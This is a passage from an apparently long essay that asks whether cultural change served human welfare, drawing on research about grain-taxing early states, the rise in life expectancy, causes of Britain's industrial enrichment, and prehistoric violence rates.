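A ruler can tax farmers who have no surplus. If the ruler seizes 50 of the valley's 200 units each year, the 200 farmers are left with three-quarters of a unit each, and deaths outnumber births. The population falls until 150 farmers have one unit each again, and the other 50 units feed the ruler's household and troops. Each remaining farmer then eats as much as before the tax, but only after years of hunger, early deaths and fewer births.

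To test the idea, Mayshar and colleagues compared 1,248 societies that ethnographers had described, ranging from those with no authority above the village to large states. Rulers might have forced people to grow grain, so to separate cause from effect, the researchers used how much the soil and climate in each place favored cereals over root crops. They found that cereal farming led to more layers of authority, but found no such effect for fertile land in itself. Societies that lived on root crops had about as little hierarchy as societies that didn't farm.

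Most of those descriptions date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the first states. The researchers found the same pattern in the locations of ancient cities, and again after Columbus, when ships carried new crops between the Americas and the Old World. They accept that no single test is conclusive, but the agreement among such different data makes the argument fairly strong. They also take the results to suggest that farmers served their own interests by preferring crops that were hard to seize, and that hierarchy and states developed where farmers had no good alternative to cereals.

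The political scientist James Scott argues in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states were short of labour because their subjects tended to run away from taxes, forced work and epidemics. He says that rulers replaced them with captives and slaves, and that some city walls may have served to keep cultivators in as well as enemies out. He suggests that many subjects may have been better off after their state collapsed. Much of the evidence is indirect, because states produced most of the written records and fugitives left very few. But if Scott is right, the spread of states is weak evidence that people wanted to live in them.

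House sizes give a rough measure of how unequally people shared the proceeds, though a big house may just hold a big family. Timothy Kohler and colleagues (2017) compared houses at several dozen archaeological sites using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all houses are the same size and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all the space. The typical value was about 0.17 for hunter-gatherers and 0.35 for societies with large-scale farming. This difference is consistent with the tax argument, since a household can accumulate grain and land but not fresh meat.

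States offered something in return. Stored grain attracts bandits as well as tax collectors, and in Mayshar and colleagues' model, farmers do better under a selfish ruler than with no ruler, because he keeps bandits away and can commit to taking less than they would. This protection would have mattered a great deal if life without states was as violent as some archaeologists believe. The researchers mention that leaders may also have organised shared granaries against bad years, and that grain's durability may have encouraged trade, though they can't distinguish these explanations with their tests. But the model only compares grain farmers with and without a ruler, so it doesn't show whether either group lived better than people who foraged or grew roots and had less that anyone could steal.

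### How long is the long run?

The remaining reply is that later generations gained. Without farming there would have been no cities, writing or modern medicine, and almost everyone alive today owes their existence to it. Some of the recovery came long before modern times. In Europe, Marciniak and colleagues found that height relative to genetic expectation rose through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages, until Iron Age people were 3.3 cm above the Neolithic level. They suggest that later innovations may have relieved the hunger and disease of the first farmers. But most of this difference disappeared once they adjusted for ancestry, so the arrival of taller peoples could account for much of it.

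If the evidence is taken at face value, the recovery was extremely slow. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and describes "6000 Years of Gradual Recovery". Elsewhere there may have been no recovery for most of the period. South Asians kept getting shorter, and Meinzer, Steckel and Baten cite a large study of skeletons from the Americas in which health and height trended downward over the millennia before 1492.

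Six thousand years is about 240 generations. A tracking claim can still hold if it covers a long enough period, because people now live far longer and eat far better than early farmers did. But most of the rise in income came after about 1800, when some economies escaped Malthusian conditions, and the period since then is less than 2 per cent of the time since farming began. Someone who applied the claim to the spread of farming in 5000 BC, and expected benefits within a few centuries, would in many places have been wrong by thousands of years. If the claim allows for such delays, people today can't use it to judge whether a practice now spreading will be good for them, their grandchildren or anyone they could plausibly plan for.

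## Why do people now live so much longer?

Farming took thousands of years to benefit the people who lived by it, if it ever did. Child deaths fell much later and far faster. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) compiles estimates for societies as different as ancient Peru, Iron Age Mallorca and 17 groups of hunter-gatherers. In nearly all of them, about half the children died before adulthood. In Sweden, 40 per cent still died before the age of 15 in the three decades after 1750. Today about 4 per cent of the world's children die before that age, and the rate has fallen in every country.

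Life expectancy also rose late. According to Our World in Data's *Life Expectancy*, no region had a life expectancy above 40 years in 1800, and the world average was still 32 in 1900. Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026) reports a World Health Organization (WHO) figure of 73.3 years for 2023, though people spend about ten of those years in poor health. The share of newborns dying before the age of five fell from more than two in five in 1800 to nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024 (Parrou and Kraus, *Child mortality fell to a record low*, 2026).

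Reliable national records begin with Sweden, which set up the first office for population statistics in 1749. World figures for the years before 1950 are averages of scattered historical estimates, with little from Africa or Asia. Records are still thinnest where child death rates are highest. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that the 20 countries with the highest rates have 44 per cent of the world's under-five deaths but supply only 11 per cent of the data. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates death rates for every country, recently changed its methods. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) reports that the new estimates of death rates at ages 5 to 14 in sub-Saharan Africa are on average 87 per cent higher than the previous ones.

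None of this puts the overall rise in doubt. Even if the estimates for 1800 were ten years too low in every region, life expectancy would still have risen by more than twenty years since then. Birth rates and population growth also provide an independent check on past child death rates. Couples had far more than four children on average, yet populations barely grew, so a large share of those children must have died before they could become parents.

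### Children and averages

Life expectancy at birth is the average age that people would reach if they faced this year's death rates at every age of their lives. It can be as low as 36 even when adults typically live to 60, if many children die. Suppose that of 100 newborns, 40 die at the age of one and the other 60 die at 60. The average is (40 × 1 + 60 × 60) ÷ 100, or 36.4 years.

| Change | Life expectancy at birth | Further years expected at age 20 |
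|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 40 |
| Child deaths fall from 40 to 4 | 57.6 | 40 |
| Adults die at 70 instead of 60 | 42.4 | 50 |
| Both | 67.2 | 50 |

Each child saved adds 59 years to the total years lived, compared with ten for each adult who lives to 70. A fall in child deaths can therefore raise life expectancy at birth by 21 years without changing the life expectancy of a 20-year-old.

Life expectancy has risen at every age, not only for children. Our World in Data's *It's not just about child mortality, life expectancy increased at all ages* (2020) reports that in England and Wales, a five-year-old could expect to live to 55 in 1841 and can expect to live to 82 today. For people aged 50, the expected age at death rose from 71 to 83.

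### Food, drains or knowledge?

Thomas McKeown, a British physician and historian, studied causes of death in England since the nineteenth century and found that deaths from tuberculosis and several other infections had fallen a long way before doctors had any effective drug or vaccine against them. He therefore credited economic growth, better living standards and, above all, better food. The economic historian Robert Fogel later supported the argument with measurements of height and weight. He estimated in 1994 that larger bodies could account for about 90 per cent of the fall in French death rates between 1785 and 1870, and for about half of the fall in the century after that.

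McKeown argued by elimination, so his conclusion depends on considering every plausible cause properly. Szreter (2002), in *Rethinking McKeown*, objects that he gave too little weight to the politics of redistribution. Fogel's evidence has a different weakness, because childhood illness stunts growth, as hunger does, so bigger bodies could be the result of cleaner water rather than better food. Evidence from the British aristocracy may also count against the food explanation. Several scholars have argued that ducal families, who never went short of food, had no clear advantage in life expectancy until about 1750, but *Health inequality in Britain before 1750* notes that others think the advantage began earlier.

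Industrial growth often harmed health at first. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in Glasgow fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 27 around 1840, as migrants crowded into a city without adequate drains or clean water. Army records suggest that people also became shorter, in Britain around the middle of the nineteenth century and in the United States for several decades. Howard Bodenhorn and colleagues have questioned the height evidence, because most of these soldiers were volunteers, and tall, healthy men may have stopped enlisting as civilian wages rose. That objection doesn't apply to the evidence on deaths. Nosrati, Kelly and Szreter (2024), in *Infant mortality and social causality*, describe infant mortality in British industrial towns as still high at the start of the twentieth century, and as varying considerably between towns.

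Szreter, in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, argues that growth creates the means for better health but does not guarantee it. His best evidence predates the factories. From the Elizabethan period, English parishes taxed property to support the poor, and by the seventeenth century the English had become the first nation to stop dying of famine. Ireland had no such system. In 1834, Parliament replaced this relief with a harsher scheme built around workhouses, and spending fell from about 2 per cent of national income to 1 per cent. Szreter points out that the poor had no vote with which to defend the old system.

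In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s, to separate the effect of income from that of other factors. In each period, people in richer countries lived longer, and life expectancy rose most steeply with income among the poorest countries. But at any given income, life expectancy was also higher in each later period.

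As an invented example, suppose a country's income doubles between the 1930s and the 1960s while its life expectancy rises from 40 to 55. If people in countries that were already twice as rich in the 1930s lived only three years longer, income explains three of the fifteen years, and the upward shift of the curve explains the other twelve. Preston estimated that income growth accounted for only 10 to 25 per cent of the world's gain in life expectancy over those decades.

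He thought that new medical and public health techniques explained much of the rest. That is plausible, since vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides reached many poor countries in those years, but his method can't separate their effects from those of new schools or better government. Income still matters. Our World in Data calls a high income necessary but not sufficient for good child health, because the countries where nearly all children survive are all rich.

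If techniques caused most of the increase in lifespan, death rates should have fallen when cities started cleaning their water. David Cutler and Grant Miller tested this in 2005 with 13 American cities that had begun to filter or chlorinate their water at different times between 1900 and 1936. They looked at whether deaths fell when each city made the change, allowing for trends that the cities shared. They concluded that clean water explained nearly half of the fall in urban death rates over the period, and about three-quarters of the fall among infants.

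Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees reexamined the question with data from 25 cities for 1900 to 1940, correcting errors in the earlier data. They also studied sewage treatment and rules for clean milk. They found that none of these measures contributed substantially to the fall in total or infant mortality. Filtration seemed to reduce infant mortality by roughly a tenth, but infant mortality fell by much more than that over the period. The reanalysis deserves more weight because it used more cities and better data. It makes it less likely that a few big engineering projects explain the gain, so income, smaller families and what parents did at home may explain more of it.

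### How people came to believe in the remedies

For most of history, parents' desire to keep their children alive achieved very little. They could hardly have had a stronger motive, and they gave healers high status and good pay. But European surgeons bled their patients for almost two thousand years, although it did harm. Singh's theory of subjective selection holds that people keep what seems to work, so one might have expected them to give up bleeding and discover the value of clean hands much sooner. They didn't, probably because nobody could see what effect these practices had.

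People began to count outcomes across many families, and the earlier handwashing example shows why that helped. A parent who compares two households will often see the one that doesn't wash do better. Someone who compares fifty families that wash with fifty that don't will see the unwashed group do better less than once in 200 years. Counting gives this improvement without anyone needing better eyesight or more intelligence.

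Cotton Mather, a Boston minister, had learned from Onesimus, a West African man whom he enslaved, that people in Africa prevented smallpox by infecting a cut with a little matter from a patient's sores. When an epidemic reached Boston in 1721, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston tried this on more than 200 people and kept a tally. About 2 per cent of them died, compared with about 14 per cent of those who caught the disease naturally. Many Bostonians were outraged, and someone threw a bomb into Mather's house, but the practice spread. This is a good case for subjective selection, because the idea came from a man with no power or prestige.

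Counting deaths was sometimes not enough to change medical practice. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among the mothers fell from about one in ten to one or two in a hundred. Many senior doctors still rejected his advice, partly because no accepted theory explained why it should work. Germ theory, which holds that particular microbes cause particular diseases, later provided an explanation. England and Wales began registering every birth and death in the late 1830s. According to Szreter, the resulting statistics let public health campaigners show how diseased the industrial cities were.

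Death rates among American doctors' children suggest how much the new knowledge helped. Douglas Ewbank and Preston found that in the late 1890s, these children died at a rate only about 6 per cent below the national average, although their parents had money and access to every medical remedy of the time. By the mid-1920s, their death rate was about 35 per cent below average. Doctors' incomes may also have risen, but being comfortable had done little to protect their children in the 1890s.

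Most other parents took hygiene on trust from nurses, schools and health departments, which may be why mothers' schooling matters so much. Emmanuela Gakidou and colleagues estimated in 2010 that women's education accounted for about half of the reduction in deaths of under-fives between 1970 and 2009. That kind of estimate is hard to rely on by itself, because educated women are also richer and live nearer to clinics. Better evidence comes from Zimbabwe, which opened its secondary schools to far more black pupils in 1980. Karen Grépin and Prashant Bharadwaj found that children of women just young enough to benefit were about a fifth less likely to die than children of women slightly too old.

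Trust in vaccines is also fragile, because a successful vaccine makes the disease it prevents rare. Parents who have never seen measles kill a neighbour's child notice mainly the needle and the fever afterwards. The kind of visible results that once helped good practices spread are again hard for a family to see, so it has to rely on statistics that other people collect. The United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most since the early 1990s, mainly among unvaccinated people.

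### Reversals and slower gains

People don't always avoid what they know can kill them. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 65 years in 1987 to under 58 in 1994, as the Soviet economy collapsed and heavy drinking increased, even though everyone could see the harm from vodka. In the United States, Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported in 2015 that death rates among middle-aged white Americans had been rising since the late 1990s because of drugs, alcohol and suicide. Such deaths are now evident among younger adults too. According to the GBD collaborators, death rates at ages 30 to 39 in high-income North America rose by almost 50 per cent between 2011 and 2023.

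Covid-19 caused a sharper but shorter drop. World life expectancy fell to 71.5 years in 2021 and was back within 0.1 years of its 2019 level by 2023, according to WHO figures reported in The New Indian Express' *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag* (2026).

The slowdown in rich countries began before the pandemic. A study summarised in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's release *Life expectancy gains in England and Wales among worst* found that life expectancy in England and Wales rose by only 0.4 years for men and 0.1 for women between 2011 and 2016. José Andrade and colleagues (2025) found that in 23 rich countries, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast gains about half to two-thirds as large, and they attributed more than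 half of the slowdown to trends in deaths before the age of five.

Life expectancy now rises more slowly in large part because so few children die. In the last row of the table above, only four children in 100 still do. If adults die at 70, saving all four would add less than three years to life expectancy, while the earlier fall from 40 deaths to four would add 25. So slower gains don't by themselves mean that culture has stopped serving people, though the rising death rates among young Americans are harder to excuse. It would also be rash to declare a limit to life expectancy. In 1928, the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could never exceed 64.8 years, unaware that New Zealand had already passed that figure.

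### Inventing a remedy and supplying it

Most children who die today die of causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat cheaply. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) attributes the gaps between regions to unequal access to these remedies. Infectious diseases cause 54 per cent of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa and 9 per cent in Europe and Northern America. UNICEF projects that 27.3 million children under five will die before 2030 if current trends continue, and that 17.4 million of them would live if every country had the average death rates of high-income countries.

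A remedy wins acceptance when enough people can see that it works, or trust someone who has measured the results. Whether it then reaches a particular child depends on who pays and whether people in power are under pressure to provide it. In South Africa, both acceptance and supply failed. By 1996, doctors knew that combinations of antiretroviral drugs could keep people with HIV alive, but President Thabo Mbeki's government publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS and held the drugs back. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. National life expectancy fell from about 63 years in the early 1990s to about 54 in the mid-2000s. It recovered as treatment spread, after campaigners won a court case against the government.

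Longer life is the best-documented gain in the modern record, and the spread of the remedies behind it supports the tracking claim well. Inoculation, vaccines and hand-washing spread largely because they kept people alive, which is the kind of selection the claim requires. But people needed organised counting to see the benefit, and many generations lived and died before that happened. The supply of remedies is weaker evidence, because British public health and South African treatment both owed a good deal to people who could vote, sue or organise. The leverage explanation accounts for that supply about as well as the tracking claim does.

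Foreign aid for health comes closer to separating the two. Children in Malawi have no leverage over taxpayers in Ohio, yet for decades those taxpayers paid for their vaccines. Aid for health grew quickly after 2000, and child death rates fell by 3.9 per cent a year until 2015, faster than in the years since. Much of this improvement came from poor countries' own governments and families, but the aid still shows that help can reach people who cannot demand it. Donors can also cut aid, as they did in 2025, and the families who lost clinics and medicines had no vote in the donor countries. Health aid fell by just under 27 per cent that year, according to a Gates Foundation report cited in Newsmax's *UN: About 4.9 Million Children Under 5 Died in 2024* (2026), and the foundation warned that progress on child survival was reversing.

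## Did new ideas about commerce and innovation make the world rich?

A rise in incomes that began about two centuries ago paid for drains, clinics and foreign aid. The economist Deirdre McCloskey popularised the name Great Enrichment for this rise. Estimates of its size usually come from the Maddison Project, a database of historical output per person. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) presents the data in international dollars at 2011 prices, which adjust for inflation and differences in living costs. On these figures, the world's average income per person rose about fourteenfold, from a little over $1,100 in 1820 to nearly $17,000 in 2022. Britain, already one of the richest countries in 1820, went from about $3,300 to about $38,000.

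The early figures are rough. Researchers compare countries' incomes in a benchmark year, then work backwards using each country's recorded growth. If that growth is too high by just 0.2 percentage points a year, an estimate for 1820 that starts from 2011 will be about a third too low. *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) examines how the choice of benchmark biases such comparisons. But an error that size is small beside a fourteenfold rise. The figures probably also miss some of the gain, because they don't fully reflect things nobody could buy in 1820. For example, Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic would probably cure today.

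The economist Caprettini (2025) points out in *Nobel Prize in Economics* that war, epidemics or natural disasters wiped out earlier bursts of income growth within a few generations. So a good explanation of modern growth has to cover both why it started and why it continued.

### Respect for traders and inventors

McCloskey gives her explanation in three books published between 2006 and 2016. Europeans had long admired soldiers, priests and landowners, and looked down on merchants. In the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic, and then in Britain, people began to speak of trade and invention with respect. They also gained more freedom to try new things without permission from a guild, a lord or a king. One sign of the change is the word "honest", which in Shakespeare's time often meant noble or honourable. By Adam Smith's time it mainly meant truthful and reliable, so it could describe a shopkeeper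 as well as a duke.

She thinks growth required both the respect and the freedom. A carpenter who is free to build looms but ashamed of being a manufacturer will sell his business as soon as he can afford a country house. If people admire him but he needs a licence for every new loom, he may never build one.

McCloskey argues largely by elimination. Many earlier societies had trade, savings, conquest and secure property, and none had a Great Enrichment. She also calculates that most of the usual causes could have raised incomes by tens of per cent, far less than they rose. This is a good objection to any single material cause. But she may have missed a cause, as McKeown may have done with death rates, and causes can also work together. For example, driving machinery with coal requires both the fuel and people who can build an engine.

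### Scholars beyond the reach of any one ruler

The economic historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on knowledge. From about 1500, European scholars wrote to one another across borders and formed a community they called the Republic of Letters. They made their reputations by publishing work that convinced other scholars, who could check the reasoning or repeat the experiment.

Europe's division into rival states protected its scholars. After the Church banned Galileo from publishing, a printer in Leiden brought out his last great book. Mokyr argues that ideas circulated widely across Europe while no ruler could suppress them everywhere. Without a network that crossed borders, scholars in small states would each have had a tiny audience, and an emperor could have suppressed a network confined to his empire.

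Francis Bacon and his followers added the belief that knowledge of nature should improve human life. In eighteenth-century Britain this belief reached instrument makers, engineers and manufacturers, a development Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment. The spread of this belief could explain why growth continued. A brewer who doesn't know why his recipe works can't do much when a batch goes wrong. If he understands fermentation, he can correct the fault and perhaps improve the recipe, and what he learns may help someone else preserve food.

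Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products and methods replace old ones.

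Mokyr describes this as a kind of cultural evolution, in which ideas competed for acceptance. But other experts were the ones who judged the ideas, and they could accept an idea whether or not it made weavers better off.

### Wages, coal, colonies and parliaments

Robert Allen's explanation does not require a change in attitudes. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), he argues that rising wages led British producers to adopt labour-saving technology. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so it was profitable to replace workers with machines. Suppose a machine costs £30 a year to run and does the work of three people. An employer who pays each of them £12 a year saves £6 by using the machine, while one who pays £8 loses £6. Allen has calculated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for making yarn, returned about 38 per cent a year in England and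 only 2.5 per cent in France. On this account, an equally ingenious French inventor would have had little reason to develop one. Once British engineers had made the machines cheaper to run, the machines became profitable in other countries too.

Two objections somewhat weaken Allen's theory. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records suggesting that women who spun by hand earned very little, so replacing them would have saved less than Allen assumed. Allen answers that these records don't show how many hours the women worked. *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016) gives another objection, from Mokyr and the historian Anton Howes, that Britons were inventing things in so many parts of society that the right prices and growing markets can hardly be the whole reason.

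In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argues that England resembled the lower Yangzi, the richest part of China, and that both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England had coal close to its workshops and could draw on land in the Americas, while most of China's coal lay far from the Yangzi. Pomeranz calculated that replacing the American cotton Britain imported in 1830 with wool would have taken about 23 million acres of sheep pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland. Later research suggests that England pulled ahead earlier than he first thought, but the shortage of land was real. His argument is better at explaining how Britain avoided an early halt to growth than at explaining two centuries of further growth, including in countries such as Switzerland that had little coal and no colonies.

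Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson emphasise institutions, meaning the rules that determine who can own property, start a business or hold a ruler to account. In 2005, they and Simon Johnson argued that Atlantic trade made merchants strong enough to demand better institutions. Their most persuasive example is modern Korea, where North and South shared a language and a culture until 1945. After decades under different rules, the South is many times richer. This is powerful evidence that rules affect whether people can use known technology, but it does less to explain why anyone invented the technology. Institutions are also part of culture in the broad sense, since people learn them and pass them on. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, culture may still have caused the enrichment, but mainly through rules that people fought over.

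According to recent estimates, productivity in England began to grow in about 1600, almost a century before Parliament secured its power over the Crown in 1688. It grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and about 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. This timing makes it hard to credit either the events of 1688 or the eighteenth-century Enlightenment with starting the growth.

### What English books can show

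If Mokyr is right, English writing about practical science should have become more hopeful about improvement before or during industrialisation. *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) looks for this change in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900.

In their 2024 draft, Almelhem and colleagues used a program to group words into 60 topics, based on which words tend to appear in the same books. They used the topics to measure how much each book used the language of science, religion or political economy. They then scored each book for words associated with progress, taken from dictionaries and thesauruses, and for words associated with industry, such as "crane", "rope" and "coal", taken from the indexes of a late Victorian handbook of machinery.

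Books that combined the languages of science and political economy became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. Books that used industrial language became more progress-oriented from the eighteenth century, especially if they also combined science with political economy. In the draft, purely scientific works were neutral or slightly negative, which fits Mokyr's emphasis on practical uses. One high-scoring book was Martin Clare's *The Motion of Fluids* (1735), about pumps and siphons, which he wrote so that it might "be understood by the Unlearned".

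The dates are less certain than the pattern. In the draft, which covered 173,031 works, industrial books began to change in the seventeenth century instead of the eighteenth. The later date puts the hopeful language closer in time to the new machines, which makes it more plausible that the machines inspired the language. A writer in 1770 might have praised improvement because he had just travelled on a new canal. The researchers acknowledge that their regressions don't establish cause. They also don't test McCloskey's theory directly, and with only English books they can't tell whether French or Chinese writing changed in the same way.

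### Watchmakers and mills

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compared English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s to test why some industrialised before others. They found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, while literacy, banks and proximity to coal explained little.

In the 2020 draft of this work, Kelly and colleagues used the 1851 census to estimate how skilled the workers in each of 41 counties were in the 1790s. They counted the mechanics and toolmakers among men over 60, most of whom would have trained in that decade. These skills, together with wages in the 1760s and access to markets, explained about 70 per cent of the variation in the share of men working in textiles in 1831. Other things being equal, a county with 10 per cent more mechanics had a textile share about 21 per cent larger, and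 one with wages 10 per cent higher had a share about 44 per cent smaller.

Early mills could have attracted the mechanics, which would reverse cause and effect. To test this, the researchers used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, before most of the mills existed. Fees were lower where there were many skilled masters, so they helped predict a county's later skills. The results hardly changed. Skills also had no such effect on old trades like shoemaking, where machines had changed little.

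This is good evidence that skilled metalworkers mattered. An inventor's drawing was of little use without them. In 1799 an insurer valued one mill's machinery, or "clockmaker's work", at £950 and its source of power at £350. But a comparison between English counties can't show the effect of anything they all shared, such as respect for inventors or the rule of Parliament. It helps explain why Yorkshire overtook Gloucestershire in wool, but doesn't settle why England overtook China. For the same reason, it doesn't refute Allen, whose theory compares Britain with poorer countries.

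Coal also mattered more than the headline result suggests. In the draft, counties closer to coal had considerably more mechanics, because cheap heat had supported metalworking there for centuries. So the tradition of skill in those counties may be partly a result of their being near coal.

### Profits from slavery

Eric Williams argued in 1944 that profits from slavery and the trade around it financed British industry. Critics replied that the profits were too small. By conventional estimates, the slave trade itself brought in only about 0.5 per cent of national income, though Barbara Solow put the profits from holding slaves at about 5 per cent.

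National totals can't easily settle this because so much else was changing, so Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, compared places within Britain. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire, it compensated the slaveholders, and VoxEU's *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* describes payment records for more than 25,000 of them. The researchers used these records to measure each area's slavery wealth.

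Rich areas might simply have invested more in slavery, so the researchers used the weather to find differences in slavery wealth that had nothing to do with local prosperity. Bad winds lengthened the Atlantic crossing, and on longer voyages water ran out, disease spread and more captives died. Traders who lost money this way were more likely to leave the business, so the places their families came from ended up with less slavery wealth. By the 1830s, places whose traders had been luckier with the weather had fewer farm workers, more manufacturing workers and more cotton mills.

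Heblich and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole country using a model in which slaveholders invested part of their wealth near home. They estimated that Britain's national income was 3.5 per cent higher by 1833 as a result, a gain equal to about a decade's growth at the time. In the places most involved, the gain was more than 40 per cent. In the model, capitalists gained 11 per cent, workers gained about 3 per cent and landowners lost almost 1 per cent. The national estimate is less certain than the local pattern because it depends on the model's assumptions about where people invested and moved.

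It also covers only the effect of wealth. The historian Nuala Zahedieh argues against Mokyr that the Atlantic slave system created much of the demand for Britain's metalworking skills. If so, some of the skill in the county study was a product of slavery. Even then, slavery could hardly explain why income eventually rose more than tenfold, and other slaveholding societies had no industrial revolution. But slavery's part in British growth counts against the tracking claim, because the 3 per cent gain for workers leaves out the people enslaved on the plantations, and slavery spread because it was profitable for those who ran it.

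### When output grew faster than wages

British workers may have waited decades for much of a share of the gains from growth. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) named this delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of industrial workers in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) quotes Allen's finding that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent, real wages rose by only 12 per cent, and the rate of profit doubled. After the middle of the nineteenth century, wages began to grow along with output.

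Nicholas Crafts disputed both the size of the gap and its cause. ITIF (2020), a think tank that defends new technology, reports his estimates that output per worker grew by 16 per cent and wages by 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820. The shorter period explains some of the difference from Allen's figures, since output grew faster later on. But in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Crafts also found that labour's share of national income changed little.

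Crafts's result depends on the difference between real wages measured against the price of what workers make and real wages measured against the price of what they buy. Suppose a weaver's pay stays the same while the price of cloth falls by a fifth and the price of food rises enough to cancel his savings on clothes. His employer must now sell a quarter more cloth to pay him, but the weaver can buy no more than before. If he also weaves a quarter more cloth, his employer's share of it hasn't grown, but the weaver is no better off for the extra output. Crafts found that the first measure of wages kept up with productivity, while the second lagged behind.

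On this view, rapid population growth probably caused the lag by putting pressure on food and land. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, even suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome, because in a Malthusian economy the same pressure would have pushed wages down.

The national average also hides a split. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, prices rose by about half. Dividing the wage increases that Kelly and colleagues report by that rise gives roughly these results:

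| Counties | Money wages | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialising | Up 80 to 90% | Up 20 to 27% |
| Agricultural | Up 15 to 25% | Down 17 to 23% |

So "stagnation" describes few people's experience well, because many northern workers earned more while many southern workers earned much less. But the higher-paid workers in northern towns also lived with bad drains, and health can get worse while pay rises, as Glasgow's falling life expectancy in these years suggests.

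### What a cultural cause would prove

Culture probably helped cause the enrichment. Coal, colonies and high wages can help explain why growth began in Britain, but people in countries without these advantages later grew rich by using the same knowledge. The tracking claim also requires that the new ideas and methods spread because they were good for people.

The best case for this is that customers benefited. McCloskey stresses that a new product in a free market survives only if people choose to buy it, and that competitors soon copy it and bring down the price. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, with most of the rest going to consumers. Cheap cotton, for example, gave poor families clothes they could wash. Customers choosing among products is close to Singh's subjective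 selection, except that buyers have influence in proportion to what they can spend, so people whose trade disappears have little.

Rulers had reasons of their own to favour new methods. Kelly and colleagues note that Britain's navy bought instruments, iron cannon and enormous anchors, which supported the metal trades that the mills later drew on. Japan's leaders after 1868 promoted Western industry under the slogan "rich country, strong army", largely because they feared conquest. Ordinary Japanese people eventually became much better off, but the policy did not depend on that result.

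Machines could also spread without people agreeing that they were good for them. The Nobel committee's summary of Mokyr's work, quoted by INOMICS, includes the condition that "society welcomes technological change", but many English textile workers did not welcome it. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites broke machines that threatened their livelihoods, and the government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The workers' descendants gained from industrialisation. But handloom weavers had judged their own prospects fairly accurately, since their earnings fell by more than half between about 1805 and the 1830s.

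If wages rose only when employers needed more workers, bargaining power explains the benefit to workers better than the spread of good ideas. Wages started to catch up before most working men could vote, so political power can't have begun the process. Allen argues that profits eventually built up enough capital to raise the demand for labour, and cheaper imported food probably helped too. The county figures are also consistent with demand driving wages, because they cover farm labourers, who did much the same job under the same laws in Lancashire as in Wiltshire. Lancashire farmers had to compete with the mills for workers, while in Wiltshire the cloth trade was collapsing and labourers had fewer other employers.

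## Has violence declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence, from murder and torture to war, has become rarer over long stretches of history. He gave states much of the credit, because people have less reason to strike first or take revenge when a state punishes attackers. He named four other causes: trade makes other people more useful alive than dead; women, who are less violent on average, have gained influence; reading and travel help people imagine the lives of strangers; and people increasingly reason about violence as a problem to solve.

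Almost everyone would count a lower risk of violent death as a gain in welfare, so a decline in violence would support the tracking claim if culture caused it. But researchers depend on old bones for prehistory, court rolls for murder and lists of battle deaths for war, and these sources justify very different levels of confidence.

### Foragers and farmers

Pinker estimated that violence caused around 15 per cent of deaths in prehistoric small-scale societies. He gave an average of 524 war deaths per 100,000 people a year for more recent non-state societies. Many of those societies farmed, whereas all humans lived by foraging for about 96 per cent of our species' history. Thomson and Halstead therefore separated foragers from farmers in *Violence Before Agriculture*. They estimated 124 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year among the recent hunter-gatherers who probably live most like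 people did before farming, about a quarter of Pinker's average.

Pinker (2022), in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, sets out their estimates beside those for modern times:

| People | Violent deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|
| Recent hunter-gatherers | 124 |
| Foragers before farming (skeletons) | 103 |
| Recent small-scale farmers | 595 |
| Early farmers without states (skeletons) | 277 |
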